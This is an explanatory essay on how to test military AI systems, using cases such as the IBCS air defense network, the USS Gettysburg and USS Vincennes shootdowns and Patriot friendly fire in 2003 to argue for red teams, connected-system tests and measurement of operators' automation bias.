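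The story comes from one official and concerns an early prototype, and eight successes would be a small sample even if the Marines had not shared tricks. But it explains a good deal about how these models fail. The software had seen people walking but not somersaulting. A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. In one morning, eight Marines without technical equipment exposed a weakness that six days of cooperative walking had missed, so the army has little excuse for leaving out such a trial.

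### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Unlike the weather, an enemy changes tactics when a weapon starts working, and testers should summarize results with that in mind. Suppose they test a recognizer for armored vehicles against ten kinds of camouflage, and it finds 90% of the vehicles under nine of them and 20% under the tenth. The average, 83%, might be a fair forecast if the camouflage were chosen at random. But an enemy who discovers the tenth kind will use it on every vehicle, so the army should plan around 20%.

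Developers can retrain the recognizer on that camouflage, but they then have to test the new version against an eleventh kind. Testing has no natural end point because the enemy keeps adapting, which is also why no test plan in May 2023 included the Russians' response to the improved JDAM. Even 299 encounters without a failure no longer support the 1% limit, because the enemy is working to make future encounters unlike the tested ones.

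A tester can still report what a capable opponent managed to do under known conditions. A red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat the weapon, can serve as that opponent. Its result means little unless the report also states how much effort and access the team had, since a team that fails after an afternoon has shown much less than one that fails after six months.

| What the red team gets | The enemy it stands for |
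|---|---|
| Only what is visible from the ground | Troops who have just met the drone |
| A captured drone that it can test against its own vehicles | An army some months into a war |
| The model file and the training data | An enemy that has stolen the design |

The army should buy all three if it can. If it can afford only one, the second is probably the best choice for a small drone, because drones crash and enemies collect them.

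The report on the recognizer might then read: "Four people worked for 30 days on version 7 with a captured drone and ten vehicles, in daylight without snow. They tried 12 methods. The most effective one cut detection from 92% to 55%, or 110 of 200 vehicles. They found it on day 9 and found nothing better afterward." This gives an officer a rough idea of the time and equipment an enemy would need to reduce detection that much, though detection could still fall below 55%. If the team had found its best method on day 29, it would make sense to give the team more time.

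Program offices may want the red team to be weak, for the same reasons they want easy targets. The independent tester should therefore choose the team, set its budget and publish the number of methods the team tried, including those that failed. Skilled red teamers may be scarce. DOT&E says the Pentagon needs more trained cyber red teams, with more expertise in how attackers and defenders use machine learning.

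The test result should also expire. The army could require a new red-team trial after each retraining that changes the regression results, after the enemy captures a drone, and every six months in wartime even if nothing seems to have changed. Units in the field will often see a new countermeasure first. If they can send back images within days, developers can start on a fix while testers add the countermeasure to the tests for every later version.

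## Testing the weapon connected to other systems

Images of a new countermeasure help the developers only if the drone's radio can send them and headquarters can open them. The army's drone depends on at least three other systems: the radio network, the software that draws the map at headquarters, and the guns that fire at vehicles on that map. Engineers call this a system of systems, a set of separately built systems that must work together. Each can meet its own requirements while the combination fails.

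Four systems have up to six links between pairs (4 × 3 / 2), and twelve have up to 66. If a team needs two days to check each link, checking every possible link takes 12 days for four systems and 132 days for twelve.

Testing systems in pairs also misses faults that appear only when three systems interact. The drone may report a tank to both headquarters and a gun battery, and the battery may forward the report to headquarters. Headquarters then has two reports of one sighting and may treat them as coming from separate observers, even though every pair of systems exchanged its messages correctly. Twelve systems form 220 possible groups of three, so testers are unlikely to check them all.

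### Why parts that pass alone fail together

Some of these faults are simple. One program sends heights in meters and another reads them as feet, or the drone leaves a field blank to mean "not sure" and the map software displays the blank as "civilian."

Differences between clocks cause subtler failures. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second moves 500 meters in two seconds, so two radars whose clocks differ by two seconds will report it in places 500 meters apart. A command system that merges only reports within 300 meters of each other will then show two aircraft.

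Each system also keeps a numbered running record, called a track, of each moving object it detects. Two radars may number the same aircraft 104 and 731. Military networks are designed to match such tracks and make one system responsible for reporting each aircraft. If the matching fails, operators see two tracks for one aircraft (dual tracks), and a "friendly" tag on 104 may never be copied to 731.

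Version differences can break a link that used to work. If an update adds a "decoy" label to the recognizer, older software at headquarters may drop the label or show it as "armored."

Common standards help, but systems built to them still need to be tested together. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange in which one unit sends a coded question and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. Manufacturers designed equipment for a newer version, Mode 5, to NATO and American standards, but DOT&E still put it under oversight because so many programs and vendors were involved. DOT&E reported that early tests produced false targets and swapped tracks. The services and their allies later held a two-week trial off the East Coast with equipment from many manufacturers, which helped resolve DOT&E's concern that nobody had tested Mode 5 across connected systems.

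Someone also has to be responsible for the whole system, because the offices that run the drone, the radio and the map software can each show that their own part passed even if the parts don't work together. The U.S. Navy set up a program to take on that responsibility in 1998, after critical shortfalls in the connected systems it was giving to deploying ships. Two decades later, its budget documents still described concerns as new systems joined older ones and the connections became more complex.

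### The US Army's air defense network

In 2016, the US Army met many of these faults at once in its Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which links Patriot and Sentinel radars with missile launchers so that operators work from a single picture of the air. In 2015, contractors from Northrop Grumman, the system's developer, used it to defeat missile targets in two live firings. Soldiers had much more difficulty in a user test from March to May 2016, which included three 72-hour missions. DOT&E reported that the testers could assess only basic air defense missions because the software was unstable and the soldiers had too little training on it.

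In February, before the test, the IBCS software had 32 open problem reports in the two most severe categories. The system ran for only six to eight hours on average before a failure that forced operators to abort, although the standard for entering the test was 31 hours. DOT&E thought the system was too immature for a production decision, but the Army went ahead with the test.

During the test, IBCS had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without such a failure, and the requirement was 90%. If failures come at a steady rate, a 6% chance means one failure about every 26 hours, and a 90% chance means one about every 683 hours. A system that just met the 31-hour entry standard would have only about a 10% chance of completing a 72-hour mission, so the standard did little to screen out systems that would miss the 90% requirement.

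Some of the faults lay inside one piece of equipment. Workstations froze, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, long enough for an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second to cover 195 kilometers. Other faults appeared in the connections and the combined picture:

- Screens showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying.
- Network relays failed, which cut off the radar or launcher behind them.
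- IBCS couldn't operate effectively on Link 16, the radio network that American and allied forces use to share tracks.
- Operators saw dual tracks, and the systems had trouble settling which of them should report an aircraft.

The user test was also the first attempt to exchange data between IBCS and the Marine Corps' air control center, although engineers could have connected the two systems' computers in a laboratory beforehand. That July, the Army found numerous faults in the next software version through laboratory checks and short trials with soldiers, without a three-month field test.

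In August 2016 the Pentagon postponed the production decision planned for November until the contractor fixed the software. An Army spokesman said more testing by soldiers would let the Army correct the problems and set a new date, according to Defense News' *Army falls behind with new anti-missile command system* (2017). A Northrop manager told Breaking Defense that the company had made the software more robust and completely redone the user interface.

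That was the manufacturer's opinion before soldiers had tried the repairs. Software continued to cause delays and kept IBCS from starting its initial operational test in the autumn of 2021, the program office said in Defense News' *US Army's delayed battle command system begins operational testing* (2022). By then the Army had spent roughly $2.7 billion on development. The test began in early 2022, and officials approved full-rate production in 2023, seven years after the poor user test. The hold was still the right decision because the Army, unlike the F-35 program, did not build hundreds of units while it waited for working software.

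### USS Gettysburg

On the night of December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its crew of two ejected. Another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels whom the carrier's aircraft had attacked hours earlier. A redacted Navy investigation, published in December 2025, found faults in both equipment and training, which call for different tests.

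Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had been unreliable on the ship for weeks and was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. that evening. The outage alone can't explain the shots, because the link came back more than two hours before the ship fired at 11:25 p.m.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several faults in the ship's IFF. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies. It also failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft share radar data. This is a dangerous form of the dual-track problem because a jet can answer correctly and still look unidentified.

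A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability fault went beyond cruisers and was "across the board." The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, the automated combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. The ship also had less radar information that night because it had reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems.

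Investigators found that the ship had little practice working with its carrier group. Gettysburg commanded the group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. One official complained to investigators that the group's joint exercise at sea had lasted only two days, which left no time to try another method when one didn't work. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike, and its crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Investigators also found that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology, Breaking Defense (2025) reported, but they put most of the blame on the commanding officer, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent."

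The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, because earlier failures had not been reported up the chain of command. Testers can check for this kind of problem in a connected test by cutting a link on purpose and seeing whether the screen marks the old data as old and whether anyone notices.

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, so a better-prepared crew might have held fire even with broken equipment. According to The War Zone, a working IFF would have identified the jets, so better equipment might also have prevented the shots. But the Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites only the lack of integrated training, of backup on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. An officer who read only the summary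 would plan longer exercises and see no reason to recheck IFF on other ships. The Navy responded with both software repairs and 15 training initiatives.

It is unclear whether the fleet-wide fault was present when the services tested Mode 5 a decade earlier or came with a later software update. The danger was already known, because identification and data-link problems had also contributed to Patriot's shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

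### The Navy's drone boats

Responsibility is even more divided when one company builds a vehicle and another writes the software that steers it. During a Navy trial off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, and Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes one boat drifting while the other approached at high speed. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water.

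A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the trials, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the autonomy software. The pause suggests that officials had concerns about the software, but it doesn't establish that the software caused either accident.

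An invented example shows how such a breakdown could occur with no fault in either product. A boat's onboard computer holds the last throttle setting for ten seconds if commands stop arriving, so that a brief radio gap won't leave the boat drifting. The autonomy software signals a stop by sending nothing. Each company's rule is sensible and passes its tests. But when the two products are connected, a boat moving at 22 knots travels another 113 meters after the software tries to stop it.

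The same boats have since done better. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that BlackSea's GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise on July 17, 2026. Earlier that month, three of Saronic's Corsair boats struck a naval maintenance facility in Iran. This is good evidence that the boats can now carry out a mission, but weaker evidence about the connection that reportedly failed in 2025, because operators can also drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar.

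The Navy's organization may have made such faults more likely. GAO found that technologies needed by every kind of Navy drone had too little money and no specific office responsible for them, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring*. The Navy agreed and in late 2025 moved about 200 projects from 25 program offices under one executive. That executive has the authority to order a combined test, but the change doesn't ensure that one takes place.

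### Three learned models in a chain

Connections between models can also fail inside a single drone. The army's drone might use one learned model to find vehicles in a picture, the recognizer to label them, and a third model to match each vehicle with earlier sightings, so headquarters doesn't count the same tank twice.

If a drone's three models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857). The drone would therefore handle about one vehicle in seven wrongly.

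The calculation assumes independent errors, which is unsafe if developers trained all three models on the same summer images. Suppose 10% of vehicles appear in snow, and each model is right 59% of the time in snow and 99% of the time elsewhere, so it still averages 95%. Even if errors are independent within each condition, the whole chain works for 97% of vehicles in clear conditions and only 21% in snow.

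The overall average is 89%, slightly better than 86%, because the errors now tend to fall on the same vehicles. A shared weakness can therefore raise the average even though the drone is close to useless all winter.

Shared errors do more harm when designers count on one model to catch another's mistakes. If the errors were independent, all three models would be wrong about the same vehicle once in 8,000 cases, but in the snow example this happens about once in 145. Multiplying error rates in a safety argument could therefore understate the risk by a factor of 55.

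The 95% figures may be too high for models working in a chain. The recognizer may have been scored on pictures that a person had cropped neatly around each vehicle. On the drone, it gets the first model's crops, which may show only half a truck. The army should run the three models together on known vehicles and count how many of the final results are correct, instead of calculating that figure from separate scores.

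### Couplings that interface documents miss

When ordinary software systems are linked, engineers can write down the units, the length of each message and the meaning of each field. A learned model also depends on properties of its input that nobody listed, such as how bright an image is or how many pixels a truck fills.

A sensor upgrade can change those properties without breaking any written rule. Suppose the drone's new camera produces files of the same size and format as the old one but sharpens every edge. The camera office confirms the pictures are clearer, and the recognizer still passes on stored images from the old camera. But on the drone, it starts to miss tanks under netting. The US Air Force's target recognition program failed in a similar way with data from a different sensor. Testers can check for this problem cheaply by mounting both cameras on one drone, flying it over the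 same 200 vehicles and examining every label that differs between the two cameras.

Compression makes the model that a unit uses different from the one the vendor tested. A recognizer with 100 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes up 400 megabytes. To fit it on a small onboard computer, developers may round each parameter to 8 bits, which reduces it to 100 megabytes and shifts its scores slightly. Most labels stay the same, but a vehicle whose score is near the threshold can get a different label.

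If the full model mislabels 8 of 1,000 civilian vehicles and rounding in the compressed version pushes 6 more over the threshold, the error rate rises from 0.8% to 1.4%, above the army's 1% limit. A demonstration on the vendor's workstation would not reveal this. Testers can at least detect the substitution, because the identifying code they calculate from the model file will differ for the compressed version. They then have to repeat the accuracy tests on the drone's own computer.

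Problems can also arise when one model uses another's output. Headquarters might buy a model from a second vendor that alerts an officer to any vehicle the recognizer scores above 0.9. The vendor trained it on scores from version 7, which put about 20 vehicles a day above that threshold. Version 8 is more accurate but also gives higher scores, and it puts 60 above the threshold. With three times as many alerts, the officer has more trouble finding the urgent ones. Version 8 would pass every regression test of the recognizer even though it makes headquarters work worse.

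Rescaling version 8's scores might fix this in an afternoon, but only if somebody has run the two models together. The army should therefore keep a list of every system that reads the recognizer's output and test each update with those systems.

### Building up to the full chain

Testers can find most of these faults more cheaply by connecting systems in stages, much as the leading companies GAO studied tested parts alone and then together.

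| What testers connect | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The compressed recognizer on the drone's own computer, with its own camera | Error rates and speed | Whether anyone receives the labels correctly |
| The drone and the headquarters software | Mismatched units, clocks, labels and versions | Faults that need a third system |
| All the real computers in a laboratory, with simulated vehicles and radio traffic | Duplicate tracks, overload and the effect of a lost link | The effects of weather, terrain and real radio conditions |
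| Drone, radio, headquarters and gun battery in the field, with soldiers and known vehicles | How many vehicles pass correctly through the whole chain | Rare failures and crowded conditions |
| Several drones and neighboring units for several days | Endurance, clutter and confusion between units | Systems and enemies that took no part |

The Navy has built a test bed for the laboratory stage that connects real combat systems at separate land sites over a secure network and feeds them simulated radar and data links. IBCS's first link-up with the Marines would have suited this kind of test, because engineers there can stop, change a setting and try again within the hour.

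In the field, testers should record what happens at every handoff. Suppose they drive 100 known vehicles past the drone. It labels 95 correctly, 93 of those labels reach headquarters, 88 appear in the right place on the map, and 84 appear only once. If the army recorded only the final 84%, the drone, radio and map offices could each blame the others. With the full record, engineers can see that the largest loss after labeling, five vehicles, came from placing them on the map, so they should check the clocks and coordinates there first.

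A full chain is expensive to assemble, and one broken radio can waste a day for everyone. This justifies doing the earlier stages thoroughly, but not skipping the last two. After a change, testers can restart at the lowest stage it affects. A new camera means restarting at the top of the table, while testing a new map program can start with the link between the drone and headquarters.

Someone must also fund the later stages, because no single program office has much reason to. DOT&E says it has taken a leading role in coordinating assessments of cross-service kill chains (the full sequence from finding a target to striking it). The role suits DOT&E because it belongs to none of the services, but it now has far fewer staff. Within the army, one officer could control the budget for testing the drone's whole kill chain and have the authority to hold back any office's update until it has passed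 tests with the other systems connected.

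## Testing with the people who will operate the weapon

Even if the drone, the radio and the headquarters map all work when tested together, a tired soldier still has to decide whether to believe the word "armored" on a screen. Testing with well-rested experts won't show how well that soldier will make that decision, as the Navy learned with its SLAM-ER missile.

### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried an early version of Aegis, the combat system also aboard USS Gettysburg.

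Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots made loose gear fall in the control room. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about four of them.

Aegis recorded every track and every button press, so investigators could compare what the crew reported with what the crew's consoles showed. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes two large differences.

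The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, although it sent only a civilian identification code. An operator queried an aircraft by selecting its symbol on the screen, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies did not move with the symbol. The operator left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds while that area stayed over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the military code that appeared once on his display probably came from an aircraft on the ground, though the investigators could not confirm this. One officer suggested that the plane might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the identification.

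The crew also reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, when it was climbing steadily. The four large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. In the last half minute or so before the decision, a sailor announced over the internal voice circuit, eventually yelling, that the aircraft was losing height. The captain's air defense adviser repeated this without checking the readout on his own console.

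Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack has begun unconsciously rejects information that doesn't fit.

### Whether Aegis worked

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had reported the same verdict from leaked findings. The verdict was incomplete but correct, since the right altitude was available on the ship throughout the flight.

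But the investigators also recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the query area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe himself asked for more work on the displays after seeing a mock-up of the control room. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These changes suggest that the original design had not worked.

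Human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, usually count the operators as part of the system. On that view, a system has failed if its trained crew reads accurate data wrongly, whether or not the electronics worked. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, applied this standard to the Patriot air-defense system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted the Vincennes shootdown among the widely discussed warnings that Patriot's evaluators had overlooked. (MANPRINT is the army's program for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.)

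Crowe defended his verdict by pointing out that, even without the two errors, the captain faced an unidentified aircraft that was heading for his ship and ignoring his warnings. He therefore doubted that the altitude report decided the matter. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the report "may have been pivotal". The Navy had a recording of the whole event and could have tested this disagreement by replaying those seven minutes to 40 crews from other ships, with altitude on the large screen for half of them. If 15 of the 20 crews without the altitude had fired and only 5 of the 20 with it had, Crist would have been right. If nearly all the crews had fired either way, Crowe's defense would have held, and better screens would not have saved the airliner.

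The investigators rated the ship's training satisfactory, but the captain had rearranged his team for duty in the Gulf, putting his best air-defense officer in a new seat and a less experienced one in his old seat. According to Crist, this removed a check on the reports reaching the captain. Crew members can pass their individual qualifications and still perform badly together in an arrangement nobody has tried under pressure.

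Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, proposed that live missile exercises include some target drones that fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes near simulated attackers. The crew would have to hold its fire as well as hit its targets.

### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years later, US Army Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aviators. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These were two of the 11 engagements American units made in the war.

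Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each launch, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. When the army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step. The army left the war confident in the automatic mode, despite poor evidence of how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

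In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Afterward, commanders put their launchers on standby to get a second look at each target. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

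An army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the army about the automatic mode in 1992 and later led its human-performance review of the shootdowns. But the board also criticized training based on "rote drills", and others found similar weaknesses. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an army briefing blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, which had let officers' skill in following all the air traffic around them decay.

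The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since its crews engaged all nine that threatened defended areas and stopped at least eight. It blamed the shootdowns on three wider shortfalls:

- The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air-defense systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be nearly alone on the battlefield.
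- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks.

In this war, there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match. The way people worked with the machine was at most partly to blame, because more attentive crews could not have repaired the identification radios.

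### Faults that crews could have exposed

Operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include the warnings. According to Hawley, the army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

A trial with ordinary crews, run late in a long shift and at combat speed, could have checked that assumption and several others.

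| Fault | Trial that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Vincennes: officers could not see altitude on the large screens | A crew fights small boats while an airliner climbs past, and testers compare its reports with the recorded data |
| Vincennes: the query area stayed over the airport | A civilian aircraft takes off beside a parked aircraft that sends a military code |
| Patriot: crews accepted wrong classifications | The software shows a friendly aircraft as a missile, without warning to the crew |
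| Patriot: an order to get ready caused a launch | A crew rehearses the standby procedure in a simulator with a false track |

These trials are easy to design after the accidents, and nobody could have listed every fault beforehand. The standby procedure didn't exist until after the war began, so no earlier test could have covered it, although a simulator might have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

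Flying more aircraft past Patriot would not have been enough, because shootdowns were rare. There were two in 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500. At that rate, testers who flew 1,000 friendly aircraft past the batteries would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no shootdowns. The wartime rate near a battery was probably higher, because many of the flights never came close to one. Even so, testers have to introduce such errors deliberately and watch what the crew does, rather than wait for the errors to occur naturally.

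The army tested revised Patriot software with soldiers in 2006. According to Hawley, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and the conditions that had caused the wartime shootdowns were still too frequent. The unit had finished its training without reaching the expected skill level, which made it harder to judge the new software. The army's evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than army training had prepared them for, but the request to release it largely ignored this.

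Hawley found that testers had treated soldiers' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could cover. Soldiers new to a system are poor judges of what they have failed to notice, so their answers can't replace a record of what they did.

### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated aid. A user may fail to notice a problem because the aid raised no alarm, or may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The Patriot shootdowns are examples of the second kind of error, but we can't tell from them how strong the bias is, because nobody ran the same engagements with crews who lacked the automation. The Vincennes shootdown is a weaker example of automation bias, because Aegis had the right altitude and the crew relied too much on each other's reports.

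The army could measure the effect for its vehicle recognizer by showing soldiers armored vehicles under three conditions. Suppose the results, all invented, are these:

- Without the recognizer, soldiers find 85% of the vehicles.
- When the recognizer labels a vehicle correctly, soldiers find 96%.
- When the recognizer misses a vehicle, soldiers find 55%.

The aid raises the share of armored vehicles soldiers find from 85% to 96% when it is right and lowers it to 55% when it is wrong. On clear days, when the recognizer finds 94% of the vehicles, soldiers using it also find about 94% (0.94 × 96 + 0.06 × 55 = 93.5). In snow, when it finds only 60%, they find about 80%, which is worse than working alone. Soldiers do equally well with and without the aid when the recognizer finds about 73%, and a commander could use that figure to decide when they should switch it off.

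Testers would need many crews for this, because a good recognizer makes few mistakes to study. On a clear day, it would miss only about six of 100 armored vehicles. Planting 20 more misses would teach soldiers to distrust the recognizer, and the test would then understate the bias. Instead, 12 crews could each see 100 vehicles with six misses, for a total of 72 cases. The planted misses should be ones the recognizer really makes.

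### Skill loss

People who let a machine do a job also get less practice at it. According to Hawley, operators who mostly monitor are slower to notice an abnormal situation and to take over. General Michael Vane, who asked for the Patriot review, described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that airlines have seen a similar loss of basic proficiency in pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls.

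Skill loss can distort the comparison in the army's trial. Suppose that after a year with the recognizer, soldiers working alone find 75% of armored vehicles, down from 85%, while the other figures stay the same. The recognizer now seems to help in snow, where soldiers using it find 80%, even though they found 85% before they had it. The army should therefore measure how well soldiers do without the recognizer before they first use it, and again every few months.

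Practice can slow the loss, but Hawley warns that simulators have trouble reproducing the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in. He found that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in Patriot tests, particularly when events departed from the script. So during part of each trial, the crew should not know what is coming.

### When most alerts are false

When 20 of 1,000 vehicles are armored, more than a third of the recognizer's alerts are false even if it meets both of the army's requirements. That share grows as armored vehicles become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 are armored, the recognizer flags 9 of them and about 10 civilian vehicles, so an alert is slightly more likely to be false than correct.

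If only one vehicle in 1,000 were armored, about one alert in 12 would be real. For 90% of alerts to be real with 10 armored vehicles among the 1,000, the recognizer could mislabel only about one civilian vehicle, a rate of 0.1%, which is a tenth of the army's limit.

A field trial with equal numbers of armored and civilian vehicles may teach soldiers to trust the drone's alerts too readily. If testers drive 100 of each past the drone, the recognizer flags 90 armored vehicles and about one civilian vehicle. Nearly 99% of the alerts are then real, so soldiers who accept every alert get excellent scores. They carry that habit to a road where more than half of the alerts are false. Other soldiers may start ignoring the screen after weeks of false alarms. The trial would miss both problems.

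The realistic mix is expensive to stage, because 100 armored vehicles would have to appear among 10,000. The army could cheaply record civilian traffic, insert a few known armored vehicles, and have soldiers watch the feed for a full shift. Live trials could then use an even mix and measure only the recognizer's own error rates.

### What changes with a learned model

The software on the Vincennes and in Patriot followed written rules, so an engineer could in principle have told the crews exactly when those rules would fail. A learned model has no such rules to explain, so soldiers have to discover its limits by using it.

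Many models attach a confidence score to each label. A score of 0.9 is useful if about 90% of the labels with that score are right. Whether they are depends on the mix of vehicles, even if the model performs the same on each type. Suppose the developers calibrated the scores on a set in which half the vehicles were armored. An "armored" label with a score of 0.9 would then be nine times as common for armored vehicles as for civilian ones. On a road with 10 armored vehicles and 990 civilian ones, the odds that a vehicle with that label and score is armored are 9 × 10 to 990. That is a chance of about 8%, so a soldier who reads "90%" on the screen would be badly misled. Testers should check the scores against the mix expected in the field, then run the trial with and without them to see whether soldiers decide better with them.

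Updates can also undo what soldiers have learned about a model. Suppose version 7 wrongly labels 20 tracked excavators as armored in a month, and soldiers catch 18 of the errors because they know it has trouble with excavators. Version 8 makes only 12 errors, but they all involve buses in deep shadow, and soldiers catch 4. Eight errors now get through instead of two, although the model has improved by every measure the developers use. A short crew trial should therefore follow any retraining that changes which vehicles the recognizer gets wrong, even if its overall accuracy rises. A rollback should also be followed by a trial, since soldiers who have adjusted to version 8 must remember which errors version 7 makes.

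Testers can check whether soldiers understand the recognizer's limits by asking them to predict its mistakes. Before the recognizer labels 100 scenes, each soldier marks the ones they expect it to get wrong. Testers then count how many of the recognizer's mistakes the soldier predicted and how many of the soldier's warnings were false. The percentage of correct predictions is less useful, because if the recognizer gets 20 scenes wrong, a soldier who predicts no mistakes is right 80% of the time without showing any understanding of its limits.

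### More decisions per hour

Targeting aids are also meant to speed up decisions. Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the Pentagon expects to raise the pace of operations. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

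How much that person can do depends on the time available. If a careful check of one alert takes 90 seconds, a soldier can check 40 an hour. That is enough for 20 alerts an hour, but at 80, half go without a careful check. If alerts are wrong as often as in the example of 19 alerts, about 21 of the unchecked alerts each hour are false. The soldier still approves every target, so a report that a human made each decision would be accurate, but it would not show that each alert was carefully checked.

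The army could run the same crews at 20, 40 and 80 alerts an hour and find the rate at which they stop catching errors. It could then cap alerts below that rate, or add soldiers. Under a cap, some real targets will escape while they wait in the queue, and testers should count those too.

A few weapons have no workable cap. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack may call for nearly autonomous defense, and that operators who trust the automation too little could lose the battle. In these cases, the useful human decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses whether to allow the automatic mode. The test should add many friendly aircraft partway through and record whether anyone turns the mode off.

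### What to measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, calls for testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm. It also calls for measures of accuracy, response time and workload. These are the right subjects, but the manual sets no pass marks and does not yet apply to generative AI. It also calls for testers to evaluate whether users have confidence in the system. Patriot's crews had plenty of confidence in theirs, so a better question is whether soldiers' trust falls when the system becomes less accurate.

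For the recognizer, testers should record at least these results:

- **Error detection:** the share of the recognizer's wrong labels that soldiers catch, with missed tanks and false alarms counted separately.
- **Override rates:** how often soldiers reject a label when it is right and when it is wrong. Two crews may each reject 10 labels out of 100, but one may have rejected the 10 wrong ones and the other 10 that were right.
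- **Time to decide:** the median and the slowest tenth, since an average can hide the few decisions that come too late.
- **Performance when the aid is wrong:** how often the crew still reaches the correct decision, compared with soldiers who have no aid.
- **Performance without the aid:** the same soldiers' results with the recognizer switched off, before they first use it and again after months of service.

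Testers should take these measurements from the soldiers a unit would normally assign, not its best operators, both early in a shift and near the end.

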